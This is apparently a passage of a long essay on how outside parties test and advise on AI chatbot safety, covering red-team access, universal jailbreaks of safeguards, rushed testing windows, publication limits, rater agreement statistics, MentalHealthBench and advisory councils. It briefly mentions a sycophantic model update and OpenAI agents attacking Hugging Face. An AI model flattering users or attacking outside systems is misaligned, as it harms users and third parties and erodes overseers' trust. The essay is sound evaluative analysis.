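This access made the testing more efficient. The testers knew from the policy guidance exactly what OpenAI meant to block, and the monitors' reasoning could help them understand why something got through. But the access makes the results harder to apply to ordinary attackers, who have none of these advantages. OpenAI says the institute found some failures that would have been much harder for such attackers to find. Granting the access was still sensible, because the purpose was to find and fix faults, not to estimate how often the public could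 exploit them.

The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5's release in August. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings that had let harmful material bypass moderation, fixed problems in how it enforced its policies, and trained some classifiers further. It also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to test whether its monitoring had improved.

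According to OpenAI, the institute believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. The announcement gives no success rates from before and after the work, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the institute later tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse and again found a universal jailbreak, which worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. This suggests that a company can't assume stronger protection in one field will carry over to another. It doesn't show that the biological safeguards had weakened, because the test covered a different model and subject.

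### Time, money and permission to publish

Most outside testers get less access and very little time. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The last figure below comes from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and the others come from miclchen.

| Model | Tester | Time |
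|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | 4 business days |

These test lengths may not be typical, since many companies and testers never publish them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses models' biological capabilities, had agreed to five days with Astra and had already reduced the scope of its work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long, and the public learned more from that than it would have from a rushed all-clear.

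Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that testers are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power." OpenAI's 2025 account of its terms explains its policies on confidentiality, access and pay, but gives no reason for the length of its testing windows.

The tested version may also differ from the released one. METR spent its seven days testing an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, a copy saved before the model was finished. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Including the launch candidates is better, but even a test of the exact launch version goes out of date. The outside testing of GPT-4o ended in June 2024, and OpenAI released the sycophantic update ten months later under the same model name.

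OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it has published excerpts from its contracts. One requires testers to keep confidential their own work, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement, and to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Another lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model, and most of its other restrictions end after two years. OpenAI warned members of the Red Teaming Network that their work might stay confidential indefinitely.

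OpenAI says confidentiality lets it share information that testers need, and that it reviews their publications to protect secrets and correct factual errors. Publishing a jailbreak before the company has fixed the flaw could also help attackers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also worry that evaluators working on their premises could take trade secrets to rivals. These concerns justify delaying or removing some details, but not changing a tester's conclusions.

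Confidential information can be hard to separate from findings. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI's review of METR's gpt-oss article left the conclusions unchanged, but that OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to an unpublished draft. METR had compared that draft with the final paper while discussing how OpenAI followed up one of METR's recommendations. The edit was small, but it removed evidence of whether OpenAI had acted on outside advice.

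Reuters reported that, as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators, who work inside the companies, could publish. Both had promised such evaluators editorial freedom a month earlier. Anthropic replied that this was not true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. In November 2025 it had said that it would "review and approve" publications, so it had either softened its position or stated it more precisely.

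The nonprofit Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* before starting a six-week assessment of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, can ask for redactions, and will not let Transluce publish results about models used only inside the company. But Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know where the gaps are. It will also give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

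In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Critics of the wider four-organisation programme objected that evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and that some must involve OpenAI before speaking with employees it has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

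OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. It argues that the field needs stable funding. Red teamers may also spend hours reading disturbing material, which is another good reason to pay them. Ahmad and colleagues recommend protecting them with fair pay, mental health support and informed consent.

Refusing payment removes only some of the pressure on a tester. METR takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, but it said in one report that its free use of their products and its work with unreleased models encourage it to stay on good terms with them. After METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that worry about deterring companies from inviting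 outsiders to investigate serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Testers have little to gain from admitting this, so it is good evidence that the pressure is real.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers with plenty of time and complete freedom to publish hold 300 conversations with a chatbot and see no dangerous answers. The chatbot could still give dangerous answers fairly often. If it fails in a share *p* of conversations, and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

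(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a chatbot passes all 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A chatbot that fails in 1% of conversations would still pass all 300 about one time in 20. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

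A 1% failure rate would be serious for a chatbot used as much as ChatGPT. If a million people each had one conversation about suicide in a week, 10,000 of them could get a dangerous answer. The 1% figure is an upper bound, so the true rate could be far lower, but 300 trials without a failure would not show that.

Even the 1% bound holds only if the 300 conversations are a random sample of the ones that matter, but red teamers choose their prompts. They usually pick difficult ones, which can make the chatbot look worse than it is in ordinary use. But they may also miss the situations in which it fails most. If all 300 prompts mention suicide explicitly, we learn very little about how the chatbot responds to people who only hint at it.

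Chosen prompts are rarely independent either. Suppose the testers had only ten ideas and wrote 30 versions of each. If the chatbot handles all versions of an idea similarly, the test is closer to ten trials than 300, and the upper bound rises to about 26%. An automated test built from a few red teamers' reports has the same weakness, however many variations it contains.

An average failure rate is also a poor measure of safety against a determined attacker, who learns from each attempt and can reuse whatever works. Someone who knew about the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest filter design would not need the 198,000 attempts its testers made. OpenAI therefore recommends that reports on safeguards describe the attacker the test represents, the exact safeguards tested, and how much effort the testers could put in. If testers tried only simple prompts and found no failures, their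 result does not show that the safeguards would stop more complex attacks.

With more time, testers can find a way past protections that at first seemed to work. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, worked with OpenAI to test the security of ChatGPT Agent. The center found two weaknesses but at first thought that the product's other protections made them useless to attackers. After further analysis, it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

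Finding a failure is easier to interpret than finding none. If other testers can reproduce even one dangerous answer, they have proved that the chatbot can give it, however unusual the prompt. They still don't know how many users will get such an answer. To estimate that, they would need a random sample of real conversations, which only the company can provide.

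## Clinicians and crisis organisations that write and grade answers

Judging a chatbot's answer to a man who hints that he wants to die is much harder than spotting the obvious failure when a red teamer gets it to describe a suicide method. Companies ask clinicians and crisis organisations to help decide what a good answer looks like, and sometimes to grade the answers. OpenAI has published figures on how often its clinicians agree, and disagreement is frequent enough to matter for any score based on their judgement.

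### OpenAI's Global Physician Network

OpenAI describes its Global Physician Network as a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with the October 2025 update to ChatGPT. Each did at least one of four things: write ideal answers, analyse the model's answers, rate the safety of answers from different models, or give general advice on the company's approach.

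OpenAI did not say how many clinicians did each task or how long they worked. Its count of 170 could include a psychologist who wrote 200 ideal answers for training, which would have shaped the model directly, and another who commented on the approach in a single call and may have changed nothing. OpenAI also called all of them "mental health experts", although they include primary care practitioners. Including family doctors makes sense because they treat many depressed patients, but a reader of the headline might assume that all 170 were psychiatrists.

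Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed 1,814 answers in the samples OpenAI gave for its three areas: 677 on psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, 630 on suicide and self-harm, and 507 on emotional reliance. If 170 people had shared these equally, each would have read about 11. The true average would be higher, because OpenAI measured agreement between raters and so must have had more than one person rate some answers. A smaller group probably did most of the rating.

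Language models, not clinicians, graded the tests behind the compliance rates of 91–97% that OpenAI published with the update, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In its announcement, OpenAI presented the 92% score on psychosis and mania as the share of answers "compliant with our desired behaviors". The addendum lists what appears to be the same result, 0.926, as the share of answers containing nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. This is a lower standard, which a curt refusal could meet, though few clinicians would call such a refusal ideal.

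Smaller projects can be more open about who did the work. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, thanks its six clinical raters by name and describes what the authors did. It also discloses that Kivira Health, with which some authors are affiliated, paid for the engineering. Readers can look up the raters and judge the conflict of interest for themselves. OpenAI may have good reasons not to name 170 people, some of whom might receive abuse for helping an AI company, but it could still publish how many people did each task.

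### How often the raters agree

OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed about 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

The raters were not necessarily careless, because Saltz and Leibowicz found that the industry has not agreed on what an appropriate answer to someone in crisis is. Clinicians have structured tools for assessing patients, such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives them a common language for how serious a risk is. But the scale doesn't show how a chatbot should word its reply. Some clinicians question whether anyone should assign risk levels at all, because people labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned. A rater reading a transcript has even less information, because the strongest predictor of suicide is past behaviour and the user may not have mentioned any.

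Clinicians can also disagree about what role a chatbot should play. Some crisis hotlines use a method called Question, Persuade and Refer, in which trained members of the public ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and direct them to it. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted asked whether chatbots might do something similar. A clinician who likes that idea will mark down an answer that offers a helpline without asking whether the user is thinking of suicide, while a colleague who thinks software should not assess risk may prefer that answer.

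The 71–77% also includes some agreement that would have happened by luck. Two raters who flipped coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The chance agreement depends on how often the raters call an answer bad. Suppose two clinicians agree on 75% of answers, which is within OpenAI's range. If each judges half of the answers bad, chance alone would make them both say "bad" 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both say "good" another 25%, so the chance agreement is 50%:

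κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

If each judges only a fifth of the answers bad, they will agree by chance much more often, mostly because both usually say "good". The chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%:

κ = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22

So 75% agreement can be respectable or not much better than chance. OpenAI's announcement gave neither a kappa nor the share of answers that the clinicians judged bad, but it called the reliability "fair". By a common convention, "fair" means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. At 75% agreement, a kappa in that range would mean that the clinicians judged about 20–30% or 70–80% of answers bad. But OpenAI may just have meant that the agreement was reasonable.

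*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a project on guardrails for mental health chatbots, reports both measures for two raters who judged the same 94 items.

| What the raters judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which of seven categories applied | 81 of 94 (86%) | 0.79 |
| Crisis resources | 80 of 94 (85%) | 0.59 |
| Minimum standard for referral | 76 of 94 (81%) | 0.50 |

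The first two rows have almost the same raw agreement but very different kappas. Judging from the figures, chance would have produced about 33% agreement on the seven categories and about 64% on crisis resources. The kappa for referral is imprecise, because only 14 items were negative and a few changed ratings could move it a lot. Even so, someone who saw only the raw percentages would wrongly conclude that the raters agreed about crisis resources as well as they did about categories.

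### What disagreement does to a compliance rate

A single compliance rate is also harder to interpret when raters disagree, for example if two clinicians grade the same 200 answers and agree on 150 of them.

| | Each judges half bad | Each judges a fifth bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both say good | 75 | 135 |
| Both say bad | 75 | 15 |
| They disagree | 50 | 50 |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.22 |

In the right-hand column, each clinician approves 160 answers and rejects 40. Each would therefore report a compliance rate of 80%, even though they reject only 15 of the same answers.

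The company then has to decide how to count the 50 disputed answers. If it counts an answer as bad whenever either clinician objects, the compliance rate is 67.5%. If it requires both to object, the rate is 92.5%, even though the chatbot and the clinicians' opinions are the same. A compliance rate of 92.5% therefore means little unless the company also says how it treated disagreements.

A strict clinician will be strict with every model, so much of the effect cancels out if the same people grade two models under the same rule. OpenAI's claim that its experts saw fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o is therefore more informative than an absolute rate would be. However, OpenAI did not say whether the raters knew which model had written each answer, and raters who know may expect the new one to do better.

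### MentalHealthBench

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a set of test conversations and scoring criteria that other people can use. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance. The new benchmark also covers everyday problems, such as a difficult relationship or ordinary stress. It builds on an approach OpenAI used in 2025 for HealthBench, a general medical benchmark. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians helped build HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 separate criteria.

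MentalHealthBench has 1,215 synthetic conversations. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports in *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* that 53.5% of the conversations are not acute, 18.2% are highly serious and 28.3% are emergencies. The invented users include adults, teenagers aged 13 to 17, carers and clinicians. More than 80 licensed psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries took part.

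For each conversation, two experts independently wrote criteria for a good answer, and a third reviewed their proposals. The criteria cover, for example, whether the chatbot asks for missing context, respects the user's autonomy and judges the urgency correctly. Each helpful or harmful behaviour has a weight between −10 and +10, depending on its clinical importance.

The weights can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose, as an invented example, that the criteria for the man who lost his job give 10 points for asking directly whether he is thinking of suicide, 6 for pointing him to a person who can help, and 4 for acknowledging the job loss. The score is the percentage of available points earned. An answer that asks the question and acknowledges the loss gets 14 out of 20, or 70%. An answer that offers a helpline and acknowledges the loss gets 10 out of 20, or 50%. If the direct question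 were worth only 4 points, the same answers would get 8 and 10 out of 14, or 57% and 71%, and the second would score higher. The two clinicians who disagreed about a chatbot's job would probably choose different weights.

When two experts write criteria separately, one person's habits are less likely to determine the score. But the third expert has to merge the two lists, and an easy way to do that is to drop whatever the first two dispute. A benchmark made that way would give consistent results partly because it left out the hardest questions.

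OpenAI also asked 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional support what they thought, but only about the non-acute conversations. Its researchers concluded that users' views add to professional judgement but can't replace it on clinical and safety questions. That is sensible as far as safety goes, but it means that people who have turned to a chatbot in an emergency had no say, at least through this group, in what a good emergency answer looks like.

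### An OpenAI model as the grader

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, checks the answers against the criteria. OpenAI generated four answers from each model, presumably for each conversation, which would make nearly 5,000 answers per model. Clinicians could not realistically grade that many each time a company released a new model.

Diario TI points out that OpenAI designed the test, chose the grader and published the results, and concludes that the scores are not an independent clinical validation. The grader, an OpenAI model, might also favour answers worded the way it would word them. Detailed criteria should limit this, because deciding whether an answer asked about suicide, for instance, leaves less room for bias than deciding whether the answer was good.

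Some evidence suggests that the choice of grader changes the ranking of models very little. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations selected from HealthBench. Three judge models from different companies graded the answers, and their rankings of the 20 models were almost identical. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was at least 0.92. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.92 means that two judges disagree about which model is better in about eight of the 190 possible pairs.

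Judges can agree on a ranking and still all give scores that are too high. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CounselBench*, worked with 100 mental health professionals to evaluate answers to patients' questions, and found that language models acting as judges overrated the answers and missed safety concerns that the professionals had noticed. The answers came from human therapists and from older models such as GPT-4, and newer judges may well do better. Still, a benchmark like MentalHealthBench is probably more reliable for telling which of two models is better than for measuring how good either one is.

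### Invented conversations and uneven topics

OpenAI had good reason to use invented conversations, since it could hardly publish what real people had told ChatGPT about wanting to die, and nobody else could repeat the test without published conversations. But invented users may describe their distress more clearly than real ones do, which would make the test too easy. *Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* criticises existing mental health benchmarks for relying on synthetic or poorly validated data, and warns that this could lead people to overestimate the models.

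Better information about real conversations can make simulated users more realistic. For a test it published in August 2026, Transluce designed its simulated users using anonymised findings from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about their mental health. Even a tester that designs its own test may therefore need the companies' help to make it realistic.

The mix of topics also affects the overall score. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined 332 mental health conversations from HealthBench. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8% of them (about 89 conversations), suicidal crisis for 4.5% (about 15) and psychosis for 0.9% (about 3). A model could mishandle all three psychosis conversations and its average would barely change. The paper recommends publishing separate results for each group and comparing them with human experts'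 results.

MentalHealthBench has a much larger number of serious cases, including about 344 emergencies, so it provides much more evidence about how models handle them. An overall average could still hide a weakness, since a model that scored 50% on emergencies and 80% on everything else would get about 72%. OpenAI's researchers also warn that the mix of topics doesn't match how often they come up in ChatGPT, so the average doesn't describe what a typical user gets. They report that models have improved but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency, a finding that is more useful than the average to someone choosing what to fix.

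### The crisis organisations that advise Anthropic

Anthropic says it has worked with two outside organisations on suicide and self-harm. One of them, ThroughLine, supplies the helplines in Claude's banner. Outsiders can check these helplines by trying the services. An AI company is poorly placed to keep such a list accurate worldwide on its own.

ThroughLine's other contribution is harder to see. Anthropic says it worked closely with the organisation to learn the best ways to respond empathetically in a crisis and built them into its product, but the clearest effect Anthropic has described is the general advice against refusing to engage. An organisation that connects people to helplines may also be inclined to recommend them, even to people who avoid them.

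In December 2025, Anthropic said it had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal or self-harming thoughts to advise on how Claude should handle conversations about suicide. Someone who has had such thoughts may know that a phone number in the first line of a reply can feel like a dismissal, which a clinician grading the same reply might overlook.

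Anthropic said the association's guidance would inform how it trains Claude, designs its product and evaluates the results. It did not name the experts or give an example of an answer they had changed, which is understandable because the project had just started. Comparing a few answers from before and after the guidance would later show whether it had made a difference.

Anthropic did not say that either organisation grades Claude's answers, or explain who or what judged the answers in its suicide and self-harm tests. It did say that people check a sample of the automated grades in its sycophancy tests. OpenAI's agreement of 71–77% and Claude Opus 4.5's score of 98.6% on single messages measure different things, and Anthropic gave no figure for how often its own graders agree.

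## Advisory councils and what happens to their advice

An advisory council can comment while a company is still deciding which features to build and who should get them, whereas clinicians who grade answers judge what a chatbot has already written. In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on a plan for erotic chats, which the members reportedly all opposed. The feature still hasn't launched, but that doesn't prove OpenAI took their advice.

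### Who sits on OpenAI's council

OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025, having consulted many of the members informally earlier that year. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* counted eight members, with expertise in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) listed six:

- David Bickham, who studies how social media affects young people's mental health and development
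- Mathilde Cerioli, who studies how AI affects children's cognitive and emotional development
- Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist who studies online technology and mental health
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist who creates digital games for mental health
- David Mohr, who studies how technology can help prevent and treat depression and anxiety
- Robert K. Ross, a former paediatrician who ran a large health foundation

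The original members came from institutions including Stanford and Oxford, but nobody on the shorter list is from either university. OpenAI gives no reason for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone left over a disagreement.

Members of OpenAI's advisory council advise the company, ask it questions and help define healthy use of AI for people of all ages. They meet regularly to discuss subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. In September 2025, OpenAI said the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions but that the company would remain accountable for its choices. It repeated at the council's launch that it remained responsible for its decisions.

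As its one example of the council members' influence, OpenAI said that some of them had helped it decide, before the council formally existed, which parental controls to build first and how to word the alerts to parents. Careful wording matters in an alert telling parents that their child may be in danger. But OpenAI already intended to build the controls, and a company can accept advice about wording much more easily than advice to abandon a product.

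On launch day, Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, pointed out that the council had no specialist in suicide prevention, even though the Raines were already suing OpenAI over their son's suicide. OpenAI's physician network included people who worked in crisis intervention, but that only partly fills the gap. The council advises on broader questions, such as when to alert a parent, and a suicide-prevention specialist would have had a lot to say about those.

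### The plan for adult mode

OpenAI had begun to loosen its rules on sexual content before it formed the council. Nolan (2025) explained in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that the February 2025 Model Spec allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The Decoder reported that he had not warned his employees.

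The announcement drew immediate criticism. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust OpenAI's age checks. Altman replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and would still put safety ahead of freedom for teenagers.

OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT's "Adult mode" in December 2025. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* that Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo that month and told staff to focus on the core ChatGPT experience. The launch slipped to the first quarter of 2026.

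OpenAI briefed the council in January. The members unanimously opposed the planned adult mode, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by The Decoder and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to them. One member mentioned users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it planned to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

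Altman's defence doesn't answer the council's objections. A psychologist's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's on whether adults should be free to read erotica, because that is largely a question of values. But several council members study subjects closely related to the factual question of whether erotic conversations with a chatbot make lonely people dependent on it.

In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson who said the company wanted to work on higher priorities for more users, such as intelligence and personalisation, and that "getting the experience right will take more time". OpenAI then confirmed that the feature was on indefinite hold, Thubron reported in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that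 OpenAI had set no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

### Did the council stop it?

Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* links the postponement to the advisers' warnings. The warnings may well have contributed, since OpenAI postponed the launch within about two months of the briefing and gave internal concerns as one reason. But OpenAI's employees had raised similar concerns, including compulsive use and the loss of real relationships, so OpenAI may have meant only theirs.

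Several facts suggest that other problems mattered more. The December delay came before the January briefing. OpenAI told the council that it would go ahead anyway, and the spokesperson's explanation in March didn't mention the council. The company had other reasons to wait. Its age prediction system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. Thubron reported that investors were worried after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, some of them minors. OpenAI was also turning towards products for businesses, and had scrapped its video app, Sora, less than a week before it confirmed the hold.

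The council's advice probably strengthened an existing case for delay. Internal records could show whether it did, especially a document giving the reasons for the March decision, or the launch conditions from before and after the January briefing. If the members' advice led to stricter conditions, it had an effect even if the spokesperson never mentioned it.

Without those records, OpenAI's next decision will help show how it treats the council's advice. More accurate age checks would address the risk to minors but not emotional dependence among adults. If OpenAI fixes the age checks and launches the feature without studying dependence, it will have rejected half of the council's advice.

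### Five terms that decide a council's independence

A council's independence depends largely on who picks its members, whether the company pays them, what data they can see, whether they can speak publicly, and whether the company must reply to their advice.

OpenAI also consults a group of mathematicians on different terms. In September 2026, the company said an unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems. It had already faced strong criticism over how AI companies were releasing such results, and it approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the mathematicians instead set up an independent group, with OpenAI's agreement, and invited others to join. The group, known as AGMAI, has nine members and is based at the Institute for Advanced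 Study in Princeton.

| Term | Expert Council | AGMAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members | OpenAI | OpenAI approached some, who invited the rest |
| Pay | Not stated in OpenAI's announcement | None |
| Access to data | Briefings; anything further is undisclosed | Some confidential information; extent undisclosed |
| Freedom to speak | Not stated in OpenAI's announcement | Free to comment, except on confidential matters |
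| Company's duty to reply | None announced | None announced |

A company that picks every member can avoid its harshest critics and may prefer people it already knows. Ross, for example, had served on a commission that advised OpenAI's nonprofit on its charitable work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem*. But handpicked advisers can still object, as the unanimous opposition to adult mode shows.

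Belanger described the council's members as experts OpenAI had "hired", but the company's announcement doesn't mention pay. Paying them would be reasonable, since unpaid work favours people with secure salaries, but readers can't take a financial tie into account if they don't know whether it exists. AGMAI's members accept no payment, and the Institute for Advanced Study provides their legal, technical and communications support.

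Advisers also need data to test their concerns. To judge whether erotic chats cause dependence, the council would want to know how romantic conversations already affect people's use of ChatGPT and their contact with friends. Members who get only a briefing can raise the possibility but can't estimate how common the problem is. The published accounts of the January meeting don't show whether OpenAI told the members about the 12% error rate.

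The public learned of the council's opposition from a newspaper, while OpenAI published a member's praise of Trusted Contact in its own announcement. When readers see only the advice that suits the company, the council looks more supportive than it is. AGMAI's members have more freedom. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says they have signed nothing that limits their public statements beyond obvious confidentiality requirements. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, reports that OpenAI also accepts their right to offer unsolicited advice.

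Neither group has said that it is entitled to a reply to its advice. OpenAI did reply to the reviewers of its gpt-oss experiments.

### What OpenAI did with the mathematicians' advice

AGMAI publishes its recommendations, so outsiders can compare them with what OpenAI later did. The recommendations concern the release of research, not the protection of vulnerable users, but they provide a much clearer record of how OpenAI treats outside advice than anything available for the Expert Council.

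AGMAI's nine members acknowledge that they aren't representative, so they were right to ask mathematicians how AI companies should release results. They received more than 600 replies. The group's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, makes recommendations that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents chose to take part, so this doesn't establish what most mathematicians think.

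A week later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and said it had drawn on the group's advice. The table compares the main recommendations with accounts of the release in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

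| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Published results from an unreleased model |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used GitHub, while exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Name the model and publish its prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost | Published some reasoning summaries and an average for computing, but no model name or prompts |
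| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on its attempts at about 4,000 problems |
| Put proofs into a form that a computer can check, where possible | Did this for many proofs and promised more |
| Credit earlier ideas and make the papers readable | Promised better citations and explanations in future releases |

OpenAI followed much of AGMAI's advice about how to publish, but not its request to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI had said that AGMAI would not advise it on how fast to advance its internal mathematical research, and this request came close to doing so. The members still put it at the top of their recommendations, which is good evidence of their independence.

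OpenAI had only a week, so it could hardly have rewritten 722 papers in a more readable style. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for withholding the prompts, since OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt. The prompts would help outsiders assess how much the model did without human help. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

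The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the association accused OpenAI of overlooking the central premise of AGMAI's advice. The accusation is fair about the opening request, but it omits the recommendations OpenAI followed.

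### Asking the public

Some questions about how a chatbot should behave depend more on values than on expertise, and a panel of psychologists or mathematicians can't answer those for everyone. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with the rules in its Model Spec and found that they largely agreed with them.

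LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) put the agreement at 80% and reported that participants were originally from more than 50 countries. A sample of 1,000 people is large enough for a rough overall picture. If it were random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But if the participants were spread evenly over 50 countries, there would be only 20 per country, with a margin of about 22 points. The survey therefore can't reliably show whether a rule that most participants accept would seem offensive or too strict in a particular country.

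OpenAI used the disagreements to draft proposed changes. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the exercise, the company adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set others aside because it objected in principle or thought them impractical. The changes covered the guidelines on generating political content, according to LLMBase. OpenAI also released the survey data, so other researchers can look for disagreements that the company missed or chose not to act on.

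OpenAI still drafted the proposals and decided which to adopt, so the participants had no more power than the Expert Council. But the company published the data and reported what it did with the proposals, which made the participants' influence easier to trace. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is continuing to invest in this kind of public feedback.

A survey is less useful for deciding how to answer someone in crisis. Most participants will have little experience of suicidal thoughts, and an answer that seems kind to them could still be dangerous. Public opinion could reasonably help decide whether adults should have access to erotica, but it couldn't establish whether erotic chats make people dependent on a chatbot.

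### Should a council have a veto?

A company can make changes faster if its council cannot block them. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update, it took about 24 hours to restore the old model. If a council that met once a month had needed to approve the rollback, users would have had the faulty version for longer. However, a company could limit the council's veto to new features and remain free to make urgent repairs.

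It is also clear who is responsible when the council has no veto. If the council had approved adult mode and a user had then come to harm, OpenAI could have pointed to that approval. AGMAI says that a company remains responsible for its own decisions.

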